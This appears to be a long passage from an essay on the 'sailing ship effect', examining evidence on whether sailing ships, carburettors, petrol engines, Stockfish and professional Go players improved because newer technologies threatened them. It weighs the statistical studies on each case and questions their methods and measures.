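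But the test could entirely miss a slow and steady response. Suppose the threat from steam raised the growth rate of sailing ships from 1 to 2 percent in every year from 1865 to 1914. Sail's growth would not vary with steam's from year to year, so neither model would detect any influence. Ward and Howells both wrote about this kind of lasting change. Measuring it requires an estimate of how sail would have grown without the threat from steam, and the later sample contains no years before steam was a serious competitor. Together the two studies cover the whole century, but comparing a significant result in one with an insignificant result in the other does not test whether the relationship changed. A single model of all the years, with a possible break around 1865, would test this directly.

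### Tonnage as a measure of quality

Damásio and Mendonça have good reasons for using average tonnage. Larger hulls carried cargo more cheaply and took much trial and error to build, so size is some indication of technical skill. Yearly tonnage figures also exist for both kinds of ship over a whole century, which is not true of most other measures.

But tonnage leaves out much of what made a sailing ship better. Hatton (2024), in *Sailing Ship Technology, Navigation and the Duration of Voyages to Australia, 1848-85*, analysed 311 voyages by emigrant ships from British ports to Adelaide. Shorter passages were associated most strongly with clipper-style design, ahead of tonnage and iron construction. Average tonnage captures neither design nor the reduction in crews that supports Ward.

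The measure may work better for windjammers, the large iron and steel sailing ships of the late nineteenth century. In a thesis on the evolution of sailing ships, Cannon found that the average windjammer had more capacity than a clipper and also sailed better against the wind. However, Damásio and Mendonça note that the bulkiest steel windjammers handled badly.

Average tonnage can also rise without any improvement in the ships. Suppose a fleet has 100 sailing ships of 200 tons and 100 of 1,000 tons, for an average of 600. If steamships replace half of the small ones, the average rises to 733 tons, an increase of 22 percent, even though the remaining ships have not changed. This selection effect would make the growth of steam predict growth in the average tonnage of sailing ships. It could have happened here because steamships took over the shorter routes first. If smaller sailing ships worked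 those routes, each advance by steam would have removed more of them from the fleet. Owners who stopped ordering small sailing ships would also have raised the average size of new ones.

Retreat from routes where steamships competed would have a similar result. Owners who moved from short routes to long-distance trade in grain or nitrate had reason to buy bigger ships, because they carried more cargo and made fewer stops. Steam would then be part of the reason ships grew, but the owners would be adapting to a different trade rather than trying to match steamships on the old one. Separating these changes from better design requires records of individual ships, including their age, route and builder.

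### Iron and steel as a common cause

New hull materials could have made both sailing ships and steamships larger. Damásio and Mendonça accept this, describing the growth in capacity of both types as a long-term trend that came from materials and methods suited to either.

A common cause can produce Granger causality if it affects one technology before the other. Suppose the price of steel plate fell in 1880. Steamship yards, which had more experience with metal hulls, built larger ships in 1881, and sailing-ship yards did so in 1882. Growth in steamships would then predict growth in sailing ships a year later, even if sailing-ship owners had ignored steam. Controlling for GDP would not remove this link, because the price of steel can fall whether or not the economy is growing.

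Damásio and Mendonça argue that using only the previous year's values prevents bias from the two technologies influencing each other at the same time, and that their explanatory variables are unrelated to whatever the model leaves out (no endogeneity). Using past values does help with influence within a single year, but not when an omitted cause, such as cheaper steel, affects steamships first and sailing ships later.

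Adding the price of iron and steel, or the share of new ships with metal hulls, to the model would be a partial check. If the weight on steam then fell close to zero, materials would be the likely explanation. If it stayed large, the reason could still be that builders of sailing ships borrowed knowledge from steamships, as with the iron hull, rather than that they responded to a threat.

The finding for 1865 to 1914 is therefore weak evidence of a response to competition. A common cause explains it at least as well, because the lag was short and builders of both kinds of ship used some of the same materials. The finding for the earlier period has the same weakness, since sailing ships may have helped steamships to improve before 1865, or both may have benefited from better shipbuilding that reached sailing ships first.

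### Comparing routes

A stronger test would use the difference-in-differences method to compare sailing ships on routes that steamships entered early with those on less exposed routes, which steamships entered late. Builders could buy cheaper iron and steel whatever route their ships would sail, but steam competition reached some routes decades before others. If sailing ships improved more on the early-entry routes, materials alone would not easily explain the difference.

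Galofré-Vilà and colleagues collected suitable records of voyages to Barcelona, including origins, types of ship, travel times and cargoes. They compared voyages across origins, months, years and shipmasters to estimate how much time steam saved, and found that it saved most in winter. A researcher could use the same records to check whether sailing ships' travel times fell more on the routes that steamships entered early. Following the same shipmasters over time would help to separate the effect of better ships from the effect of a change in who sailed them.

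Hatton's voyages to Adelaide could be part of the less exposed group, since steam reached the Australian route late. But they are an imperfect baseline because owners could move ships between routes. If competition on the Atlantic led an owner to order a better ship that later sailed to Australia, the comparison would count the improvement in the wrong group and understate the effect of steam. Records of where owners first meant to use each ship would reduce this error.

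## Car engines: carburettors against fuel injection, petrol against electric

The statistical tests on ships used averages for whole fleets. Research on carburettors followed individual manufacturers, so it can show which firms improved the carburettor and what else they were developing at the time.

A carburettor mixes petrol into the air entering an engine. The air speeds up as it passes through a narrow throat, which lowers its pressure, and the low pressure draws in petrol through small, precisely sized holes. Pressing the accelerator pedal opens a valve that lets more of the mixture through. Electronic fuel injection does the same job with a pump and a controller. *An Emission Comparison Between a Carburetor and an Electronic Fuel Injection System* (Swanson, 1991) describes a version for small engines. In this version, a pump keeps the petrol under pressure, and the controller uses stored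 tables to set how long the injector stays open when the engine is starting, warming up, accelerating or running normally.

Chrysler briefly offered the first production electronic fuel injection system in 1958 but dropped it because it was unreliable. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Electrojector and D-Jetronic*, Volkswagen introduced a more successful Bosch system for 1968 to meet American emissions standards. Fuel injection had largely replaced the carburettor by the late 1980s, according to Hemmings Motor News, a magazine for car collectors.

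Emissions rules helped fuel injection early on. Fidalgo (2022), in *Breakthrough*, writes that the carburettor began to decline in the 1980s, when tighter limits made catalytic converters necessary. The type of converter that became standard works well only if the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of petrol by weight, and a purely mechanical carburettor cannot hold that ratio steadily. The same limits also gave carburettor makers a reason to make their product more precise, whether or not they feared fuel injection. Petrol prices rose sharply twice in the decade after 1973, which made efficiency more valuable.

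### Snow on the "last gasp"

Daniel Snow, a management scholar then at Harvard Business School, studied what he called "last gasps", the rapid improvements in old technologies just as a new one threatens them. The strategy scholar Rita McGrath summarises his 2008 article, whose examples include manual typesetting and steel bicycle frames. Snow attributed the improvements to retreat and borrowing, and rejected the conventional explanation that managers invested urgently in an old technology once they felt threatened.

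In his account, retreat raises performance in two ways. One is the selection effect, which would occur here if carmakers first fitted fuel injection to the models whose carburettors wasted the most petrol. The other is real improvement, because a firm left with fewer markets can concentrate on them and learn to serve them better.

The New York Times' *Staving Off a Spiral Toward Oblivion* (2009) cites Snow as saying that technology borrowed from electronic fuel injection significantly extended the carburettor's useful life. Only companies that were also developing fuel injection benefited. CBS News' *When Does Your Product Need to Die?* refers readers to Snow's working paper on the subject, which has "absorptive capacity" in its title. The term means a firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge, which depends on what its own engineers already know.

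The "feedback" carburettor of the 1980s shows what such borrowing could look like. According to Ramblerlore's *Revisiting the feedback carburetor* (2024), an enthusiast's account, it was generally the previous year's model, improved and given electrical control of the fuel mixture. It worked well when new, but its control system aged badly and mechanics struggled to diagnose it. Measurements on new cars would therefore overstate how much drivers benefited over a car's life.

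Snow's comparison of firms helps separate the possible causes. All carburettor makers faced the same challenger, and those selling in the same country faced the same emissions limits and petrol prices. These pressures alone did not enable a firm to use fuel injection technology in its carburettors; it also needed experience with that technology. But firms that could afford to develop fuel injection probably had more money and better engineers for carburettors too, so their carburettors might have improved faster anyway. A fairer test would compare how fast each firm's carburettors improved before and after it began work on injection.

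Even if borrowing from fuel injection explains all the improvement in carburettors, the threat of replacement may have prompted the borrowing, since a carburettor maker that did not develop fuel injection could expect to lose its business. Snow's finding is evidence against a rush of investment in carburettors, but it does not show that they would have improved as much without a threat.

Typesetting, another of his examples, seems to fit the conventional explanation better. Mergenthaler Linotype and Intertype made machines that cast type from molten lead. According to The New York Times, both companies invested heavily in photographic typesetting after it appeared in 1949, but kept developing mechanical machines through the 1950s and 1960s. The speed of those machines more than doubled. Newspapers kept using them to put off the expensive retraining that the new technology required, and The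 New York Times itself used them until 1978. This looks like deliberate improvement, but a doubling over twenty years is only about 3.5 percent a year, and without speeds from before 1949 nobody can tell whether that was an acceleration.

### Racing and retreat

Adner and Snow argue that retreat can be profitable because customers who all buy the same product may want different things from it. A producer may notice these differences only when a new technology gives some customers a better choice. The customers who stay show what the old technology still does well. The producer can then adapt it to them or look for a new market with similar needs.

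Besides hospital pagers, Klein mentions vinyl records, whose sound many enthusiasts prefer to digital recordings, and fountain pens, which calligraphers prefer to ballpoints. These products could survive without outperforming their rivals in general use. An old technology that races the new one must outperform it, or at least improve enough to keep ordinary customers from switching.

A firm may also retreat because it lacks the resources to compete. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A new look at older technologies* describes a case from Adner and Snow's paper, a maker of lithography equipment for the chip industry. A restructuring had left the company short of resources, so it decided to stay out of the next generation of the technology.

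Manufacturers who kept improving carburettors ended up selling them to a much smaller and more specialised group of customers, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, in which Nathan Furr and Snow summarise their later research. These firms had raced, but they ended up in much the same position as firms that retreat. Measuring only the carburettors still on sale at the end would therefore mix the results of the two strategies.

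### Furr and Snow: active firms and hybrids

In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow (2012) give threatened firms a more active role than Snow's earlier work did, and argue against the view that such firms cling rigidly to a doomed technology. They tested their argument on the entire carburettor industry over twenty years and described the firms as "rational, active, and innovative". They attribute a last gasp to efforts to "innovate, reallocate, and recombine", which correspond roughly to deliberate improvement, retreat and borrowing.

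This account restores deliberate effort as a cause, which Snow had played down in 2008, and keeps his other two causes. The two accounts differ partly in interpretation. An electronically controlled carburettor could be a by-product of research on fuel injection or an invention meant to defend against it, and it would perform the same either way. Records of why firms approved the project would be better evidence of motive than measurements of the carburettor.

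Furr and Snow's 2024 study covered carburettor makers from 1979 to 1992. According to INSEAD Knowledge, firms that concentrated on carburettors improved them faster than they had before fuel injection arrived. Firms that built hybrids of the two technologies improved their carburettors more slowly, but the hybrids performed better.

The acceleration among firms that concentrated on carburettors is the kind of evidence Howells asked for, since it compares their progress with an earlier rate. The cause is still uncertain, because in the earlier period emissions limits were looser and petrol was, for the most part, cheaper. American cars as a whole were also improving quickly. Adjusted for changes in size, performance and features, their fuel economy improved by about 5 percent a year from 1975 to 1990 and by only about 2 percent a year after that. This general push for efficiency may explain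 some of the carburettor's acceleration.

Rules and fuel prices affected every firm, so they don't easily explain the difference between the two strategies. But firms chose their own strategies, and a manufacturer with a promising carburettor design had more reason to keep working on it, while one that had run out of ideas had more reason to try a hybrid. The first manufacturer would then have improved its carburettors faster even if the choice of strategy had made no difference.

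Counting hybrids such as the feedback carburettor as carburettors, rather than as separate products, also makes the old technology appear to improve much more. In 2015, Furr and Snow found borrowing, which they called "spillbacks", among hybrid makers. This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding of slower progress in traditional carburettors, but the two are compatible if the borrowed knowledge went mainly into the hybrids.

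The 2015 study also found that firms that developed better hybrids went on to make better fuel injection products, an effect called "spillforwards". This fits the later finding that hybrid makers were more likely to survive and to switch successfully. Hybrids could therefore prolong the use of carburettors while preparing their makers for fuel injection.

Furr and Snow estimate that better carburettors and hybrids together slowed the adoption of fuel injection by about 25 percent, or one year, and that about 18 percent of car models kept carburettors for a year longer. Without that delay, the change would have taken about four years if the slowdown means that adoption took 25 percent longer, or about three if it means that each year's progress was 25 percent smaller. A one-year delay would affect 18 percent of models if fuel injection was gaining 18 percentage points of models a year, as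 it might in the steep middle part of a substitution curve.

The figure is valuable because few studies of old technologies estimate a delay, but slow adoption of fuel injection could also have led to better carburettors. A carmaker that planned to keep carburettors in a cheap model for another year had reason to order better ones from its supplier. Improved carburettors would then coincide with slow adoption without having caused it. The estimate also combines the effects of better carburettors and hybrids, so it does not show how long either alone would have delayed fuel injection.

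### Patents for petrol and electric cars

Electric cars threaten the whole petrol engine, including the fuel injection that replaced the carburettor. *The legend about sailing ship effects* uses patents to measure how much inventive effort went into each technology. It counts patent families, which group together all the patents on one invention, and assigns each to the year of its first application. For 1985 to 2012 the search found 62,422:

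| Technology | Patent families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Combustion engine | 31,614 | 51% |
| Battery electric | 20,675 | 33% |
| Hybrid | 8,797 | 14% |
| Fuel cell | 1,336 | 2% |

Combustion engines made up more than 90 percent of these inventions in 1985 and about 60 percent in 1995, while the share of battery electric cars rose from less than 10 percent to nearly 40 percent. Combustion engines then held between 60 and 70 percent until 2008, and the share of battery electric cars fell to about 20 percent. In 2010 battery patents became the largest group, and the yearly number of combustion engine patents levelled off. The study concludes that there was a temporary sailing ship effect between 1995 and 2008.

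The timing does not fit a response to electric cars very well. The same study cites research showing that growth in alternative technologies slowed after 1995 and that manufacturers withdrew some models. Combustion patents therefore increased while the electric threat was weakening, and stopped increasing when it returned. The study suggests that carmakers were reacting to the enthusiasm for electric cars in the early 1990s, and such a delay is possible because engine research takes years. But carmakers may also have decided that electric cars would not succeed for a long time and moved their engineers back to petrol and diesel. In that case, the old technology benefited because it faced no serious threat.

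The additional engine patents may also have been a response to regulation, as the study acknowledges. California adopted its zero-emission vehicle rule in 1990, and stricter limits followed there and in Europe. The study has no comparison group and does not control for regulation or fuel prices, and it calls separating their influence from the sailing ship effect "methodologically difficult". California's rules make the separation especially hard, because the zero-emission rule created much of the electric threat while related rules demanded cleaner petrol cars.

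One test would be to sort the engine patents by purpose. Emissions limits and high fuel prices give carmakers a reason to build engines that burn less petrol or produce cleaner exhaust, but not engines that are quieter or cheaper to maintain. Electric cars compete with petrol cars on all four. If carmakers also did more work on noise and maintenance when electric cars were advancing, regulation and fuel prices would be poor explanations for that extra work.

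Hybrids complicate the patent counts, as they did for carburettors. The study counts them all as new technology, although it notes that a parallel hybrid, in which the combustion engine also drives the wheels, could be considered old. Counting every hybrid as old would raise the old technology's share for the whole period from 51 to 65 percent. The old technology's decline after 2008 would also look smaller, because hybrid patents rose steeply from 2006.

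Patents gave little indication of how long petrol cars would remain in use. Several years after battery patents had taken the lead, there were 400,000 electric cars worldwide and about 700 million conventional ones, according to the study. The number of electric cars was doubling every year, but even when sales change quickly, replacing the cars already on the road takes a long time.

### A simulation of hybrids

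To find out whether hybrids help or hinder electric cars, Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi (2025), in *The hybrid dilemma*, simulated the American car market from 1985 to 2070. The model uses Lotka-Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s to describe how populations of different species affect each other. For two technologies, the standard form is:

yearly growth of X = X × (a − bX − cY)

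X might be the number of patents for electric cars and Y the number for hybrids. Then a is the rate at which X would grow without limits, b slows that growth as X gets larger, and c is the effect of hybrids. A positive c means that hybrids hold electric cars back, and a negative c means that they help. If a is 10 percent and bX is 5 percent, X grows by 5 percent a year on its own. Growth falls to 3 percent if cY is 2 percent and rises to 7 percent if cY is −2 percent.

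The model applies this approach to petrol, hybrid and battery electric cars, using data on publications, patents, new car models, laws, sales and other measures. Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi reports both borrowing and a "try-harder" effect, in which producers respond to a threat by improving the old technology. The evidence for the try-harder effect comes from a scenario meant to be hostile to petrol cars, which raises the oil price, vehicle taxes, economic growth and the energy and environmental costs of driving to 150 percent of baseline. In this scenario, some measures of petrol technology increase and petrol cars lose market share more slowly.

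This scenario cannot isolate the effect of competition from electric cars because it also changes other conditions, including oil prices and economic growth. Expensive oil would encourage more efficient petrol engines even if nobody sold electric cars. Faster economic growth also helps petrol cars, since richer households buy more vehicles of every kind. This may partly explain why petrol did better than in the baseline.

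Another of the seven scenarios comes closer to the necessary comparison. It removes battery electric cars from the market but keeps hybrids, and scientific publication on petrol cars then falls to its lowest level in any scenario. Within the model, therefore, electric cars stimulate research on petrol cars. The cause could still be borrowing, because the technologies in the model mostly help each other's technical development. The result also depends on effects estimated from past data. If research on both kinds of car grew because governments funded cleaner transport, the estimates could wrongly attribute that growth to the influence of one kind on the other.

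Hybrids contribute more knowledge to electric cars than to petrol cars, but they mostly hold back electric sales or have no effect on them. In The New York Times in 2009, Felix Kramer, who founded a group promoting plug-in hybrids, predicted that hybrids would lead to cheaper batteries with a longer range. He also expected drivers used to hybrids to become more willing to buy fully electric cars. The simulation supports his prediction about batteries better than his prediction about drivers.

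In the model, hybrids speed up the early stages of the switch to electric cars but slow its completion. With hybrids on the market, projected electric sales in the United States exceed 2 million a year in 2030 and 6 million in 2040, compared with about 500,000 and 4.5 million without them. From the mid-2040s, however, electric sales grow much faster without hybrids and end up about 2 million a year higher.

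In the model, the mid-2020s are also one of the few periods when hybrids support the market for electric cars, so it is not evidence that hybrids are slowing electric sales in 2026. But Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi and colleagues published the underlying model in 2022, and its results for later years are projections. The patent counts end in 2012, so neither study can show whether carmakers' investment in petrol engines and hybrids during the 2020s has delayed electric cars. Sales records could give a better answer if they followed households that replaced a petrol car with a hybrid. The delay depends on how many of those households would otherwise have bought an electric car and how many would have bought another petrol car.

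## Chess programs and Go players after AlphaZero and AlphaGo

Records of how fast petrol engines and carburettors improved are patchy. Those for chess and Go are much better, because every game has a result and players write down the moves. Between 2016 and 2018, programs from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind defeated the leading incumbents in both games. The incumbent in chess was Stockfish, a conventional program, while in Go it was the human professionals, because no earlier program had come close to them.

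### Two ways to judge a chess position

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers maintain. Until 2020 it searched tens of millions of positions a second and scored the position at the end of each line of play with rules that programmers had written. These rules added up the values of the pieces, then adjusted the total for features such as weak pawns or an exposed king. White might gain 1 point for an extra pawn and lose 0.6 for an exposed king, for a score of 0.4. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), early chess engines relied on human knowledge, and their superhuman strength came from the huge number of variations they could consider.

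AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, started with only the rules of chess. It played millions of games against itself and used them to train a neural network that estimated who would win from a given position and which moves deserved a closer look. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) notes that programs of this type reach superhuman strength while evaluating far fewer positions. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

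In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish's developers and other critics objected to the conditions. DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish without a library of opening moves. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use the code its programmers had written to decide when to take longer. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had analysed, which was very little for its 64 processor threads.

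DeepMind answered most of these objections in 2018 with a 1,000-game match. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. In further matches it beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening library. The dispute over hardware was harder to settle, because AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

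The Elo rating system puts the two results on one scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

AlphaZero scored 64 percent against Stockfish in the first match and 57 percent in the second, which imply leads of 100 and 52 Elo points. Stockfish's better conditions in the second match may therefore have removed up to half of AlphaZero's lead. Part of the change could also come from the slower pace, since strong programs draw more often when they have more time.

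### A small network inside the old program

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same principles. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the main championship for chess programs in 2019 and again in early 2020. Stockfish won the title back that summer, still using its hand-written evaluation. The old method could therefore still compete with the new one two and a half years after AlphaZero's first match.

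In August 2020 the Stockfish team added a small neural network to score positions. The programmer Yu Nasu had invented this kind of network two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs record where each piece stands in relation to the king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside Stockfish's existing search. The first networks learned from scores produced by Stockfish's own hand-written rules and search, and later ones also learned from Leela Chess Zero's data.

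At first Stockfish used the network in most positions and the hand-written rules when one side was far ahead in material. The developers gradually relied less on the rules, and the February 2024 release was the first without them.

The developers tested each release against an earlier one, with these results:

| Release | Gain in Elo points | Months since the earlier release | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
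| Stockfish 11, January 2020 (hand-written evaluation) | About 50 | 14 | 44 |
| Stockfish 12, September 2020 (first with a network) | About 130 | 7.5 | 208 |
| Stockfish 13, February 2021 | Up to 35 | 5.5 | 76 |
| Stockfish 16, June 2023 | Up to 50 | 14 | 42 |
| Stockfish 17, September 2024 | Up to 46 | 14 | 39 |

Stockfish gained about 130 rating points in the seven and a half months before September 2020, roughly 100 more than the 27 or so it would have gained at the pace of the previous release. The pace then fell back towards its earlier level. Even the later figures may slightly overstate the gains, because the developers began testing from deliberately unbalanced openings to avoid too many draws, which makes differences in strength look larger.

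Stockfish had improved this quickly before, without competition from a neural network program. In 2013 the project started using volunteers' computers to test each proposed change in thousands of games, and the program gained about 120 rating points in a year. A better way of developing the program can therefore produce a large gain, with or without a threat from a rival.

Stockfish's jump in 2020 came mainly from *borrowing*, since the idea of a learned evaluation came from the challenger's side. How much the threat of competition contributed is less clear. Nasu was working on shogi, not defending Stockfish, and the Stockfish team accepts any change that wins enough test games. The team would probably have accepted the learned evaluation even if Leela Chess Zero had never won a championship. But Leela's victories showed chess programmers that the idea was worth trying.

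Whether the old method improved depends on how broadly one defines it. Stockfish improved, remained a leading engine and kept its method of search, but it replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network. *Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that almost all modern chess engines now score positions this way. A 2018 prediction that programs like AlphaZero would drive out Stockfish would have been wrong, but a prediction that learned evaluation would replace the hand-written kind would have come true within six years. Forecasters who write about "conventional software" therefore need to specify which part of the software they mean.

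### Seventy-one years of Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

Professional Go players could study AlphaGo's moves but could not use the program. In 2017, other developers released programs that players could use, first Leela and then Leela Zero, which used similar methods. For any position, these programs list several good moves, each with an estimated probability of winning and a likely continuation.

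To find out how professional play changed, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. For each position KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the probability of winning after that move and after the one the human had played:

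decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 52 percent chance of winning and the human's move 49 percent, the human's move gets a score of 97. The researchers examined only the first 60 moves of each game and compared years while allowing for differences between players.

The quality of professional Go play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose clearly. The long record makes it unusually easy to estimate how play would have developed without AlphaGo. Because professionals had barely improved before, the sudden rise just after AlphaGo is unlikely to be a continuation of earlier progress.

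Shin's team also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. After 2016 these novel moves came earlier in the game and improved more than other moves did, by about 1.11 percentage points compared with 0.60.

The study's figures give only limited support to the suggestion in its title that novelty helped players improve. Before AI, novel moves scored 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they scored 0.09 points worse, so they were nearly as good as other moves but not better. By the study's definition, each game contains only one novel move, or about one in sixty of the moves examined. The improvement of novel moves relative to other moves therefore raised the overall average by less than 0.01 points. Novelty could still matter indirectly if new openings led to positions that players handled better.

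### The size of the gain and who gained most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied a shorter period in more detail. They used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019, a total of 749,190 moves. Before Leela's release in February 2017, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's best move. After the release, this average loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent.

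That average covers a period of steady improvement. When Choi and colleagues allowed for trends, they found that quality had been rising by 0.007 points a quarter before Leela. Afterwards it rose 0.116 points a quarter faster than that, an extra gain of almost half a point a year. By the end of 2019 the players were about 1.3 points above their earlier trend, roughly half of the original gap.

Players younger than 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Weaker players also gained slightly more than the best, with quality improving by up to 49 percent near the bottom and up to 45 percent in the top tenth. Serious errors, which lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, became about a third less common.

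Before Leela, professionals could already practise with Crazy Stone. A new version came out in 2015, but its rating was below 2,000 when the best humans were at about 3,800. Choi's team found no improvement after its release. They contrast this with earlier research by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that chess computers between the 1970s and 1990s helped weaker players but not those who were already better than the computer. Both results suggest that people learn most from a program that plays better than they do.

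If experts learn from a program only once it is better than they are, their improvement comes too late to delay the date at which AI overtakes them. In Go, the professionals' improvement began after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. Weaker players can learn from a program earlier, but by then it has already overtaken them.

### Access to the programs

The dates of the two events help separate the effect of being threatened by AI from the effect of borrowing from it. After March 2016 every professional knew that a machine could beat them, and Lee himself said "I must study Go more". But until Leela's release eleven months later, they had only AlphaGo's moves to learn from. If alarm at AlphaGo had been enough to improve their play, it should have improved in that period.

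Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves from the games of Korean professionals. They found that the gap between human and AI moves changed very little between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, then narrowed markedly. Choi's team date the first improvement a few months earlier, to the release of Leela, but they too estimate that the effect was small at first and grew as players used the programs for longer.

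Most South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and professional Go players in the army had little time or computing power to study with AI. They knew about AlphaGo just as other players did, so they differed from them mainly in access to AI. Players in the army showed no significant improvement. After the open-source programs appeared, the gap between human and AI moves fell by 0.28 points more among players with access than among those without.

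Military service itself might have harmed the soldiers' play, since they could enter at most one tournament a month. Shin, Kim and Kim tested this with players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect. Their sample was small, so they could not rule out a modest effect.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of Choi's research, made a similar comparison between countries. Judging by internet searches, interest in AlphaGo was much lower in Japan than in China and South Korea. Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Because Japanese players also used AI to some extent, this difference probably understates AI's effect.

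Given these comparisons, borrowing from AI explains the improvement much better than the threat of competition alone. AlphaGo may have made players more willing to study, but nearly all the measured improvement came only after they could use a program to analyze their own games.

### Memorised openings

Shin and colleagues concluded that memorising the programs' moves could not fully explain the players' improvement. Move quality still rose when the researchers excluded the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40 percent of the total. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of games had reached a sequence new to the database by move 21. Players also improved in their replies to opponents' moves that differed from KataGo's choice.

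*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an undated essay by the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale, gives a good reason to doubt these tests. Go players memorise standard sequences, called joseki, for one corner or side rather than the whole board. Early in the game the corners hardly affect one another, so a board can be new even though every part of it is familiar. In one of the essayist's games, the position had been new since move 7, but by move 36 both players had still played only memorised moves.

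The same point weakens the other tests. Early positions often have ten or more moves of almost equal value, and players know many of them. Removing KataGo's first choice leaves the other memorised moves in the data, and an opponent who plays something else may still be following a familiar sequence. The tests do rule out that players memorised whole games, but Go players do not study that way.

The later stages of the game are a better test of understanding, because memorised sequences are little help there. Shin, Kim and Kim found improvement in the first 50 moves but no clear improvement in moves 51 to 140. Choi's team found a similar pattern when they compared young and old players. Young players gained 0.203 points per move more than old players over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. If every game lasted at least 180 moves, the additional gain in moves 31 to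 180 would be about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of that in the first 30.

This could be partly because professionals now play more difficult middle games. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the parts of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would own each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and open areas changed together. From many such trials they calculated a single number for each position, called strategic tension, which is high when one move can affect several unsettled areas at once.

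Tension in professional games was higher after 2016 than before, and closer to the level in games between AI programs. Players who make the same number of mistakes in harder positions have improved, but simply counting mistakes would not show it. However, tension does not measure skill, since beginners' games have the highest tension of any human games. Beginners crowd their stones together in constant local fights.

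The rise in tension also began around 2008, long before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That seems doubtful, since those programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi's team found no benefit from a much later version. Professionals may already have been moving towards a more complex style for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case AI caused only part of the change.

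Players who improve by memorising moves have still improved if they win more games. A forecaster who wants to know how well people perform does not need to know whether they understand why a move is good. Whether they memorised or understood the moves matters when the task changes, because a memorised answer is useful only for the problem it solves.

### AI as the judge

All these measurements rely on an AI program to evaluate human moves. Players who study with AI will play more like AI. If the program gives higher ratings to moves that resemble its own, these players' scores will rise even if they are no more likely to win. The win rates also assume very strong play for the rest of the game, so a move that is best for KataGo may be too difficult for a human to follow up.

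The published checks only partly address this objection. Shin's and Choi's teams evaluated moves with different programs, KataGo and Leela Zero, and both found an improvement. But the two programs learned in similar ways, by playing against themselves, so they could favor the same kinds of moves.

Shin, Kim and Kim also tested their measure on a 13-year-old professional who had confessed to using AI in an online match in 2020. Her moves in that match were on average 1.02 points worse than the program's, compared with 2.35 points in her other games. This shows that the measure can detect copying, but not whether it is biased in favour of copying, because a biased measure would have given the same result.

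Comparing winners with losers is more informative, because the program used to evaluate the moves has no influence on who wins. Across the Korean games, winners' moves trailed the program's by 3.43 points on average and losers' moves by 3.88. The measure therefore reflects something that helps humans beat other humans, although the difference is small compared with the variation between moves.

The most direct evidence comes from games between younger and older players. The young players, who improved more according to Leela Zero, won 53.1 percent of these games in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. Bias in Leela Zero's evaluations cannot explain this increase, but age might, because teenagers usually get stronger over four years while players in their forties may decline. Choi's team estimated that better opening moves accounted for about 19 percent of the young players' additional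 success after 2017, so most of it had other causes.

Win rates between humans are also a limited measure, because they would not change if all professionals improved equally. A better test would have professionals play the same version of a program every year, with the same handicap from the program. Nobody seems to have started such a test before 2016, so the size of the improvement in playing strength is unknown. There is good evidence that professionals play the opening better, but the 30 percent figure measures agreement with AI about the value of moves, so it does not mean that the gap in strength shrank by 30 percent.

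### The gap in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones before KataGo's first move. According to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, he started the last game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99 percent chance of winning.

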